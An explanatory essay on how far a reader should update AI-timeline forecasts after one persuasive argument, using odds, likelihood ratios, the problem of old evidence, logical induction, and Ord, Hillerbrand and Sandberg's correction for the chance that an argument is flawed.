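# How far to update on one compelling new argument about when and how transformative AI will arrive

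## The question and the tools needed to answer it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will transform the world. Governments use them to plan regulation, researchers to choose what to work on, and students to decide whether to start a long degree. Forecasters can't measure the date directly, so they rely heavily on arguments, such as extrapolations of the growth in computing power or models of what happens once AI systems do AI research. Some of these arguments are very persuasive, and their conclusions can differ by decades from what a reader previously believed. How much should the reader then change their probabilities?

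In 2025 Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, debated AI timelines in writing with Tsvi in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He said he wanted the debate because his views had for years been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". After talking with Tsvi, who thinks AI still lacks several basic ideas, or with Sam Eisenstat, Demski expected superintelligence (AI that can do almost anything better than humans can) to be decades away. After talking with Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau, he expected it in less than ten years. Tsvi had told him to "argue or update", and Demski saw this as a chance to test his current view. He began the debate at about 50% for AI progress running away before 2030 and ended at "something like 30%".

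Ajeya Cotra's estimates were also unstable when she completed a much-discussed 2020 report, which forecast AI from comparisons with biology and gave a median arrival date of about 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" at the time, and that she would have given a meaningfully different number on a different day or under a different framing. Tests can show whether such swings are excessive, but they need a record of many changes, not one anecdote. Demski's case is puzzling because the AI systems of the day were the same after a talk with Tsvi as after a talk with Kokotajlo, and only the arguments fresh in his mind were different.

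### The event, the date and the path

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. His definition requires that the AI could take over the world if it wanted to and that it doubles the pace of science and technology.

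Other forecasts are about different events, though they often use similar words. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast of "powerful AI" by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. "Powerful AI" here means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi reserves "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that affect the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out. He allows that AI could be transformative without being AGI in that sense.

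The differences matter when someone updates a forecast. Ord thinks a new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate applying for entry-level jobs, and that it could need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. If he is even roughly right, an argument that makes superintelligence 80% likely within five years makes transformative AI noticeably less likely than that over the same period. So it helps to check which event an argument's probability refers to before assessing how good the argument is.

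A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. Ord's has a median of 2038, meaning he thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive before or after that year. His 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred, so the median alone leaves out most of what he believes.

The median can also exaggerate a change of mind when a timeline is split between two scenarios, as Demski described his. Either superintelligence comes before about 2030, while spending on computing clusters is still growing exponentially, or that growth reaches its limits and the chance per year drops steeply. Suppose a forecaster with a timeline of this shape puts 52% before 2030 and very little between 2030 and 2045. Her median falls just before 2030. If she lowers the 52% to 48%, her median moves past 2045, though she has hardly changed her mind. Some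 of Demski's swing between "years" and "decades" may have come from this effect. A probability for a fixed period, such as "within five years", is better to track because it doesn't exaggerate small changes in this way.

A trajectory is the course that AI progress takes, such as steady growth, a plateau, or an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Ord considers an explosion credible, but he thinks it at least as important that self-improvement might level off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits. Two people can agree that transformative AI will arrive in 2038 and still disagree about whether progress until then will be gradual or will stall and then jump.

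An argument can change a reader's view of how transformative AI will arrive without changing their view of when. This is easy to overlook with scenarios, because these detailed stories of how events could unfold have to give both. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, in which AI systems take over AI research and an intelligence explosion follows. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so the story was built around a date Kokotajlo already found plausible. A reader who finds each step convincing has learned something about the trajectory, but probably less about the year than it feels like.

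### Credences and what moves them

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a prior is their credence before they take a new argument into account. Demski's prior for an intelligence explosion before 2030 was about 50% when the debate began.

Updating is easier to follow in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

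new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a laboratory announces that it will let its newest model attempt a long research project without help. A reader who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years thinks the model has a 60% chance of success if transformative AI is that close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, so the reader's odds would go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, a credence of about 43%. Failure has a probability of 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, a likelihood ratio of one half, so the odds would instead fall to 1 to 8, a credence of about 11%.

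The same ratio moves different people by different amounts. Somebody who starts at 1% and sees the success only gets to about 3%. This is one reason an argument can seem decisive to one reader and leave another, who accepts all of it, still thinking the event improbable.

The formula can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio implied by a change of mind. Demski went from 50% to 30%, or from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 7, so he in effect gave the whole debate a likelihood ratio of about 0.43. To be consistent, he would have to say that what he heard and worked out over those weeks was a little more than twice as probable in a world without an early intelligence explosion as in a world with one, which may be right. Few people who change their minds about timelines do this calculation, though it is a useful check on whether the change was reasonable.

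A common source for a prior is a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Demski used one in the debate. By his count, AI companies had made two big changes to the way they train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They added training on human feedback in November 2022 and training on problems whose answers a computer can check in September 2024. From this rate of roughly one change every two years, he expected only one or two more before AI assistants begin to speed up the research. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they are better than none.

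A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and the base rate depends on that choice. Tsvi put the ideas that AI still lacks in a class with the great insights of intellectual history, of which most people have none in a lifetime and a lucky person has one. Demski answered that fields differ, and that in his experience a person can sit down and speed up a typical algorithm, with a few such improvements quickly adding up to a factor of 10 or 100. A breakthrough within five years would be very unlikely in the first class, while steady improvements are normal in the second. A good part of their disagreement is about which class the missing ideas belong to, and neither man could settle that from the record.

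### Arguments and data

New data is a fact that the reader did not have before, such as a benchmark result or an incident. A new argument is a new way of reasoning from facts that were already available. Demski cites one of each in explaining why he had come to lean towards short timelines. The data was the release of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, which persuaded him that the leading companies would change their methods when the old ones hit diminishing returns. The argument, from *AI 2027*, was that language models only need to keep improving at the skills AI research requires, because the abilities that lag behind can catch up later. His retreat to 30% also came mostly from argument. He considered how often new training methods had appeared and roughly when he expected the money for ever larger training runs to run out, and concluded that there was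 less room before 2030 than he had assumed.

Arguments often change how strongly a known fact counts as evidence. Tsvi's best point in the debate, which he calls the "missing update", does this. When machines began to converse fluently, people concluded that the machines were more generally intelligent than anyone had expected. Tsvi accepts that they were right to, but argues that they should also have concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. A fluent machine is then not so surprising even in a world where general intelligence is far off, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and the machine's fluency is much weaker evidence that general intelligence is near.

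This also helps to explain how well-informed people can keep disagreeing so much. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, estimate in their conversation *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that their timelines differ by a factor of about three. They presumably had access to much the same data.

One practical difference between data and arguments is that people can decide in advance how far a piece of data would move them. At the end of a long debate in *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) put numbers on how far various milestones would move their forecasts. A reader who commented on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* committed himself to "75% +" on short timelines if AI systems began to act competently on their own over many steps. Another commenter asked whether it would count if an AI often completed messy software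 tasks that take a skilled person a week. That kind of question can be answered when the evidence is data. Nobody can make the same commitment about an argument they haven't heard, because describing it to them well enough for them to put a number on it amounts to telling them the argument.

Most essays on timelines contain both data and argument. Wiblin (2026), for example, sets out seven pieces of evidence from that year and four disagreements between those who expect AGI soon and those who don't. One disagreement is about the gap between AI performance on clean tasks and on messy real-world work, which researchers have tried to measure partly by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a shop. How those managers handled staff, suppliers and government paperwork is data, but whether the gap will close as models improve is a matter of argument.

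It helps to separate data from reasoning while reading, because data is easy to count twice. For example, a reader might hear about a striking result in spring and raise their credence then. If a well-written essay cites that result as its main evidence in summer, the reader should update only on the essay's reasoning, because they have already updated on the result.

### A reader at 20%

To illustrate all of this, suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to transformative AI within five years. That is an ordinary, informed position. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, puts the chance at about one in five, as part of a case for spreading one's probability over many decades. The reader then meets a new argument that, taken at face value, implies 80%, meaning that the chance is 80% if the argument's premises are true and its steps are valid. The argument concerns the same event, uses only facts the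 reader already knew, and contains no mistake that the reader can find.

One error is to move from 20% to 80%. People defend this by appealing to "argue or update", the idea that resisting a conclusion looks stubborn if you can't say what is wrong with the argument for it. But this moves the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 16. Readers who update this far are treating it as sixteen times more probable that somebody would produce this argument and that they would find it convincing if transformative AI is less than five years away than if it isn't.

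The opposite error is not to update at all. Some people defend this by saying that experts already disagree by decades and one more clever essay won't settle the matter. *Enough about AI timelines* argues instead that we already have the evidence to act on AI risk, and that forecasts mainly invite people to quibble. This second defence is about plans rather than credences. Even if no forecast would change what someone does next year, they may still be wrong to leave their probability at 20%.

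Next month the same reader may read an equally polished argument in the other direction, one that implies 5%. If they always adopt whatever the latest argument implies, they will end at 5%, as they would have if they had never read the first argument.

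## Why an argument is evidence at all, and how strong it can be

The odds formula is easiest to apply to a new fact, but the essay that the reader at 20% has just finished contains none. Hardly anybody thinks the essay should therefore leave the reader at exactly 20%. Standard probability theory implies that it should, because it assumes an ideally rational reader would already have worked out everything that follows from the facts they know. It takes some work to find where the theory goes wrong.

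### The reader who has already thought of everything

Bayesians treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities, and they require a person's credences, or degrees of belief, to be coherent. Credences are coherent if no set of bets, each of which the person considers fair, is guaranteed to lose them money. Suppose a student is 90% sure of a theorem that happens to be true. She would consider 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is false. A true theorem is true however the world turns out, so she is guaranteed to lose her 10 cents. To be coherent, she would have to be certain of the theorem and of every other truth of logic and mathematics, including those nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reader would already see everything that follows from their beliefs, so no argument could teach them anything.

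In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber calls this standard absurd. He says that not knowing the smallest prime number above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Garber was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher Clark Glymour, who had noticed that the problem extends well beyond mathematics.

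Astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new equations for gravity explained the drift, and he offered this as an argument for them. But suppose a person is already certain of some evidence e, so that P(e) = 1. For any hypothesis h, Bayes' theorem then gives

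P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) / P(e) = P(h) × 1 / 1 = P(h)

Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when he explained it with general relativity. Evidence that is already known has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the orbit should not have raised his confidence in the theory. The same reasoning applies to an essay that argues for early transformative AI from the growth of computing power, if the reader already knows the growth figures.

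Garber thinks Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his equations yielded the orbit. The orbit was already known, but nobody had known that these equations would produce it. Old evidence should add no support, however, when somebody constructs a hypothesis specifically to account for it, because that evidence already went into the hypothesis's starting probability. For example, if a forecaster picks a model's settings so that it reproduces the last ten years of AI progress, the match earns no extra credibility. It would earn some if somebody had built the model for another purpose and it turned out to fit those years.

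### Learning without new facts

The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. A chess player may give White a 60% chance of having a forced win and raise that to 90% after ten minutes of calculation, even though the rules and the position already settle the question. The philosopher Ian Hacking reached a similar conclusion from the betting argument, with what he called a slightly more realistic personal probability. On his view, the possibilities that matter are the ones a person can't yet rule out from what they know. The student hasn't proved her theorem, so she can't yet rule out that it is false, and she can be 90% sure of it without being irrational.

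Garber thought that letting probabilities evolve in this way constrained them too little. On learning that h entails e, a person has to set P(e|h) to 1 and adjust their other credences to fit, but they can do that while raising P(h), lowering it or leaving it unchanged. In the Mercury case, P(e|h) is already 1, so they would have nothing to adjust.

He proposes to treat "h entails e" as one more sentence that a person can be unsure about and later learn, just as they might learn the result of an experiment. To allow this, he thinks of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator into which people enter only the few sentences they are working on, rather than as a scientific robot with one perfect language for everything. Inside the calculator, "h entails e" has no inner structure, so a person can give it any probability and stay coherent. He adds only one rule, that anyone sure of h, and sure that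 h entails e, must also be sure of e.

In his worked example, a person is certain of e and gives a probability of 40% to h, 40% to the claim that h entails e, and 30% to both being true. When they learn that h does entail e, their credence in h rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, because they had thought the entailment 75% likely if h is true and about 17% likely if h is false. If they had instead learned that h does not entail e, their credence in h would have fallen to about 17%.

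This result depends on the 0.3, which Garber simply chooses. If he had chosen 0.16, learning the connection would not change anyone's confidence in h. He proves that a coherent person may become more confident on learning a connection, but not that they must, and he has no method for working out by how much. Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, goes further and argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence, which he thinks has a straightforward solution within classical Bayesian theory. Other philosophers have tried to extend the approach to connections weaker than entailment, which matters for timelines because hardly any argument about them is a strict deduction. But *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* examines two such extensions, one by Hartmann and Fitelson and one by Sprenger, and finds them either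 unsound or poorly motivated. The formal repair is still in dispute, though few would say Einstein was wrong to take Mercury's orbit into account.

*Logical Induction* (2016), a computer science paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a more ambitious answer. It sets out what it takes for a program with limited powers of deduction to assign good probabilities to logical and mathematical statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explains the idea with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the program gives a theorem a probability of 50%, it will buy or sell that share at 50 cents. Very roughly, the program is a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for risk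 and a strategy that can be computed quickly enough can make unlimited profits from it over time.

Before anyone has computed a particular digit far out in the decimal expansion of pi, ten cents is a sensible price for a share that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If 7s were more common than other digits, and a quick calculation could reveal this, a trader could get rich by repeatedly buying such shares at ten cents. A logical inductor's prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern, and they can do so before the program has proved anything about those digits.

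This gives a precise meaning to being reasonable about logic without being omniscient, but it helps little in judging a single essay. The guarantee is about profits over unlimited time, so a logical inductor can still misprice any particular statement on any particular day. Its prices also improve as proofs come in, whereas only events will settle most arguments about transformative AI.

### Strength as a likelihood ratio

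If learning an argument is like learning a fact, the argument has a likelihood ratio. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) distinguishes how convinced an argument leaves someone from how far it has moved them. The second, which the paper calls the argument's force, can be separated from the reader's prior, and the likelihood ratio is one way to measure it. Two readers with different priors can therefore agree on how strong an essay is. If they disagree about its strength, they must differ about something besides their priors, such as how often people write essays like this when the conclusion is false.

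Logical validity doesn't determine how strong an argument is. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but hearing the premise couldn't make anyone more confident of the conclusion. "This drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects" is invalid but can be strong. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) uses this example to show why people have to ask how the same evidence could have come about if the claim were false. If nobody has run a trial, the argument is worthless, because a dangerous drug would have the same clean record. After ten careful trials, the same argument is a good reason to take the drug. For an essay on AI timelines, the equivalent question is which essays people would write and find convincing if transformative AI were still 30 years away.

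People seem to judge some everyday arguments roughly in this way. The review *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) in which participants read five short dialogues. In four of them, a speaker called a policy on transport, economics, a religion or smoking in parks a bad idea because Hitler had introduced the same one. In the fifth, the speaker said a film was unsuitable for children because it had been one of Hitler's favourites. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be that the policy was good or the film suitable. They then estimated what proportion of bad policies, and what proportion of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. The experimenters used the likelihood ratio from those two estimates to predict the earlier ratings, without adjusting anything to improve the fit. The predictions accounted for 92% of the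 variance between the topics.

That is a close match, but it covers only five topics, and the participants supplied the probabilities themselves, so they could have been consistent and still quite wrong about Hitler. In a study by Harris and Hahn (2009), which *Rational argument, rational inference* also covers, the experimenters supplied the probabilities. Participants looked at maps of a city divided into 100 squares. Two or three fallible witnesses had marked where a body might be, and participants judged how likely it was to lie in a given area. Bayes' theorem accounted for 91% of the variance in their answers. So people can weigh evidence quite well when they can count the relevant squares, but they have nothing comparable to count when they read about an intelligence explosion.

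### What a ratio of 16 would take

A reader who goes from 20% to 80% is giving the essay a likelihood ratio of 16. Four heads in a row would be equally strong evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair, because they are 16 times as probable with the two-headed coin. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, found the logarithm of the odds convenient because it lets us add pieces of evidence instead of multiplying ratios. In base 2, each head adds one bit, and the jump from 20% to 80% takes four bits.

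With an essay, the evidence is that the reader came across it and could find nothing wrong with it. However near transformative AI is, the probability of that can't be more than 1. So for the ratio to reach 16, the probability of the same experience when transformative AI is not near can be at most 1 in 16, or about 6%. Smaller ratios leave more room:

| Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards, starting from 20% | Highest possible chance of meeting so convincing an essay if transformative AI is more than five years away |
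|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 80% | 6.25% |

The last column is generous because it assumes that the reader would certainly come across such an essay if transformative AI were near. If the chance were only 50%, each figure would halve, and a ratio of 16 would require about a 3% chance of coming across one if transformative AI were not near.

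It's hard to believe that the chance is as low as 6%. The reader already knew the facts the essay starts from, so they hold whether transformative AI is five years away or 25. Many clever people think about those facts, and some would build a persuasive case for short timelines either way. A chance of 25% or 50% is easier to defend, and would leave the reader between 33% and 50% at most. These numbers are rough, but they don't need to be exact. Some critics say that people can't put precise probabilities on premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that it often makes no difference whether a length is 5.5 or 5.7 centimetres. Similarly, it matters little whether an essay's ratio is 14 or 18, but a lot whether it is 2 or 16.

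An argument can deserve far more than 16 when it corrects a mistake that the reader can check. Suppose the reader believes that computing power will grow about 20-fold in five years if it doubles every six months. It would actually double ten times and grow 1,024-fold. Anyone can confirm this in a minute, so the reader should drop the old figure completely. But this settles only the growth of computing power. How much AI progress a thousandfold increase would produce is a separate step in the argument, which the reader can't check with arithmetic.

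### Names, capitals and forecasts

Mark Xu points out in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people come across likelihood ratios far larger than 16 every day. Before he tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards the stranger would probably be happy to bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says so, so his answer had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. Xu makes the same point about a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and an answer from the mathematics program Mathematica. He accepts the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but thinks extraordinary evidence might be more common than people suppose.

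His view is compatible with the maxim, because the maxim is about how much evidence a claim needs, which depends on the prior. Reaching 80% takes a likelihood ratio of about four million from a prior of one in a million, 396 from a prior of 1%, and 16 from a prior of 20%. Someone who already gives early transformative AI a 20% chance doesn't think it extraordinary, so they can't use the maxim to dismiss the essay. If essays were as informative as introductions, 80% would be far too low.

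The introduction is so informative mainly because there are so many names. Suppose that people give a false name 5% of the time and pick it at random from a million. If the man is Mark Xu, he has a 95% chance of saying so. If he isn't, the chance that he gives this name is 5% of one in a million. The ratio is 19 million, very close to Xu's figure. If somebody equally honest answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether he owns a car, the chance of a "yes" is 95% if he does and 5% if he doesn't, so the ratio is 19. The additional factor of a million in the first example comes from the number of names he could have given.

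Whether transformative AI will arrive within five years is also a yes-or-no question. An essayist who is equally reliable whichever answer is true would have to be right 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time, for her "yes" to have a likelihood ratio of 16.

People also have a good idea of how honest others are about their names, because they have met many people and very few impostors. In the discussion of the post, Rob Bensinger asks whether someone who took 21 bets like the one about the driving licence would really lose more than one. People have enough experience with names, capitals and Mathematica to answer him. Mathematica is the most instructive case because its answers are pure reasoning, and people are still right to trust them. Reasoning can be very strong evidence when its users have checked many similar pieces of reasoning against the truth, but nobody has done this for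 essays about transformative AI.

Xu's more speculative examples hold up less well. He says a trader needs evidence of 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being in the top 1% (99 to 1 is enough), and thinks this could be easy to get. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, objects that a strategy that does well one year is quite likely to be average the next, and that five years of a hedge fund manager's results are almost no help in predicting the next year's. Beri also thinks people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence and ignoring the correlations between them. This is a danger with long essays. Four independent considerations with a ratio of 2 each would multiply to 16, but four that all rest on the assumption that current trends continue are worth much less. Xu is more cautious about hard questions in an earlier post, *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, where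 he suspects that if he is confused enough to work through the formula explicitly, "the evidence probably isn't that strong".

Some claims are also more likely than others to be made when they are false. One commenter would be suspicious of a man who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, because jokers and impostors prefer famous names. "AI will transform the world within five years" and "the AI boom is about to collapse" are somewhat similar, because writers have reasons to reach dramatic conclusions whether or not they are true.

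*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the post, starts with a man who says "no" when asked if he is evil. His answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2, since an evil man would say the same. A commenter adds that the "no" is still fairly strong evidence that he speaks English. Similarly, a good essay on timelines can be weak evidence about when transformative AI will come, even if readers are right to feel that they learned a great deal from it. It may be strong evidence that its author knows the field, or that a well-informed person can take a five-year timeline seriously.

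Marcello Herreshoff accepts that vast likelihood ratios exist, but thinks they mostly raise an improbable claim to the point where it deserves consideration, and seldom take it from there to near certainty. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, checking a licence could never make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a person's name. Persuasive arguments with flaws the reader can't see impose the same kind of limit, and the more common they are, the less confidence any one essay can justify.

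## The chance that the argument is flawed

Most readers discount a persuasive essay by feel. They can't find a flaw but suspect there is one, so they settle somewhere between their old view and the essay's conclusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for making this adjustment explicitly. Its examples are asteroids and particle accelerators, but the formula applies to any argument whose conclusion is a probability.

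Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and calculations are good enough for its conclusion to be relied on. X can happen whether or not A is true, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing each part as a conditional probability gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The essay's estimate is P(X|A), the probability of X if the essay's argument is sound. P(A) is the reader's probability that the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability the reader would give X if it were unsound. An essayist can supply only P(X|A), because they can't fully account, within an argument, for the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

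Suppose scientists report that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader thinks it has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total chance of the catastrophe is just over that, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

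Ord and colleagues say the correction matters much less when the reported probability is moderate; it might turn 10% into 10.001%, for example. But they have careful scientific reports in mind. Essays on AI timelines are much more likely to be flawed, so the correction can be large even for a moderate probability like 80%.

### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin relied on a flawed theory in the nineteenth century when he estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the reaction of lithium-7, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation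 error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

An essay might rest on the theory that more computing power keeps producing more capable AI. Its model would be a particular curve relating computing power to the ability to do AI research, and its calculation would find the year the curve crosses some threshold. A reader who thinks the theory is 60% likely to be right, the model 70% and the calculation 95% should think the essay about 40% likely to be sound. The calculation is the easiest part to check, but it is also the part this reader has least reason to doubt.

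Ord and colleagues ask for adequate theories and models rather than correct ones. Newton's mechanics is strictly false but accurate enough for most purposes. Similarly, a simplified growth curve doesn't make an essay unsound as long as the curve is accurate enough for the question. A curve that could be off by ten years may be adequate for predicting whether transformative AI will arrive this century, but not whether it will arrive within five years.

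### How often published reasoning goes wrong

Ord and colleagues collect error rates from several fields to show that flawed arguments are common. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large database of biomedical research. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. Auditors of spreadsheets in everyday use report error rates of around 88%.

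None of these figures measures how often arguments fail. Retractions understate it, because a paper can be wrong without being retracted. The spreadsheet figure probably overstates it, because many errors leave the conclusion intact. The figures also mostly concern slips in calculation, whereas an essay about an intelligence explosion is more likely to fail in its theory or its model. They make it hard to defend giving a long speculative essay a 99% chance of being sound, but choosing between 70% and 20% remains a matter of judgement.

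A safety study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, shows how the chance of error can build up over many steps. Physicists used about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of the collider creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

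The argument was flawed because it treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety. Nobody lives on a planet that has been destroyed, so observers would see survival around them even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion was apparently right even though the argument they had relied on was unsound.

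### What happens to the reader at 20%

The reader's essay implies 80%. If they think it has a 40% chance of being sound, and would otherwise stay at 20%, their new credence is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 + 0.12 = 44%

This moves the odds from 1 to 4 to about 0.79 to 1, so the essay has an effective likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 16. The new credence is a weighted average, in the same spirit as a correction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed for intuitive forecasts. Every ten points of soundness add six points to it:

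| Chance that the essay is sound | New credence | Effective likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 44% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 56% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 68% | 8.5 |
| 100% | 80% | 16 |

If transformative AI were not near, essays this persuasive would turn up an estimated 33% to 50% of the time. In the soundness formula, that range corresponds to a 22% to 50% chance that the essay is sound. Both methods allow for the same chance that the argument is flawed, so a reader who applies both discounts the essay twice.

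The reader can also estimate soundness by going through the essay's main steps. Suppose the steps are that computing power will keep growing, that this will produce AI systems able to do research, that those systems will greatly speed up AI progress, and that science and industry will quickly use the results. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The reader again ends up at about 45%, even though they found every step convincing.

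If the steps tend to be true or false together, the chance that all of them hold is higher. It could be as high as 80%, which would put the reader's estimate at 68%. Correlation therefore helps an argument that needs all its steps, although it weakens one that adds up separate reasons for the same conclusion.

A second argument helps most when it would still hold if the first failed. Physicists argued this way when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. They first argued that any black hole would decay. If it didn't, it also couldn't shed its electric charge, and we would know it was harmless from similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain stars would still rule out a black hole that grew fast enough to matter. If the reader at 20% finds two independent essays that each have a 40% chance of being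 sound and each imply 80%, there is a 64% chance that at least one is sound. That supports a credence of about 58%.

### The fallback

Ord and colleagues call the fallback the most difficult part of the formula to estimate. It may need to be lower than the reader's original 20%, because that figure could already have included some chance that a good case for early transformative AI existed. If the best available case fails, that chance shrinks. Similarly, if a lost dog has a 20% chance of being in the park and searchers don't find it in the most likely corner, they should be less confident that it is in the park at all.

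With a fallback of 15%, the reader ends at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 41%.

The fallback also has to be consistent with what the reader believed beforehand. If q is the chance they would have given, before reading, that an argument like this one was sound, their original 20% should equal 0.8q + 0.15(1 − q), which makes q about 8%. A fallback of 15% therefore suits someone who thought there was about an 8% chance that a sound case of this strength existed. The fallback should be exactly 20% only if the reader gave that possibility no weight, perhaps because it had never occurred to them.

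How far the fallback should drop depends on where the 20% came from. If it came from the history of other technologies, it should change little when an essay about computing power fails. Someone who based it on a vague sense that computing power would be enough has lost much of their reason for it and might fall back to 10%, which would still leave them at 38%. If the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, a ten-point change in the fallback moves the final estimate by six points. That is enough to be worth thinking about, but readers are likely to be much less sure of the argument's chance of being sound than of the fallback.

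### Arguments that claim near certainty

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He would be much less confident, even if he knew nothing else about the election, because people who build models make mistakes more than once in a billion times.

One objection is that a bug could just as easily have made the incumbent's chances look too low. Alexander replies that weak evidence moves people less from their prior, which he puts at 50% for the election. If a hallucinating man reported that an angel had given the incumbent the same enormous odds, nobody would adopt them because they were equally likely to be too high or too low.

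He accepts tiny probabilities in cases such as a lottery with a billion players. Somebody may have rigged the draw, but Bob has no more reason to think it favours him than anyone else, so he should still put his chance of winning at one in a billion. The prior is already that low, so no argument is needed to push it down.

Alexander concludes that if someone is only 99% sure that an argument is sound, the argument can lower their probability for a claim by a factor of 100 at most. Some people in online discussions had put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world at around 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. The physicists who assessed the collider's safety in 2008 pointed out a gap in that reasoning, which is that black holes from cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might not. They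 closed the gap with evidence from white dwarf stars.

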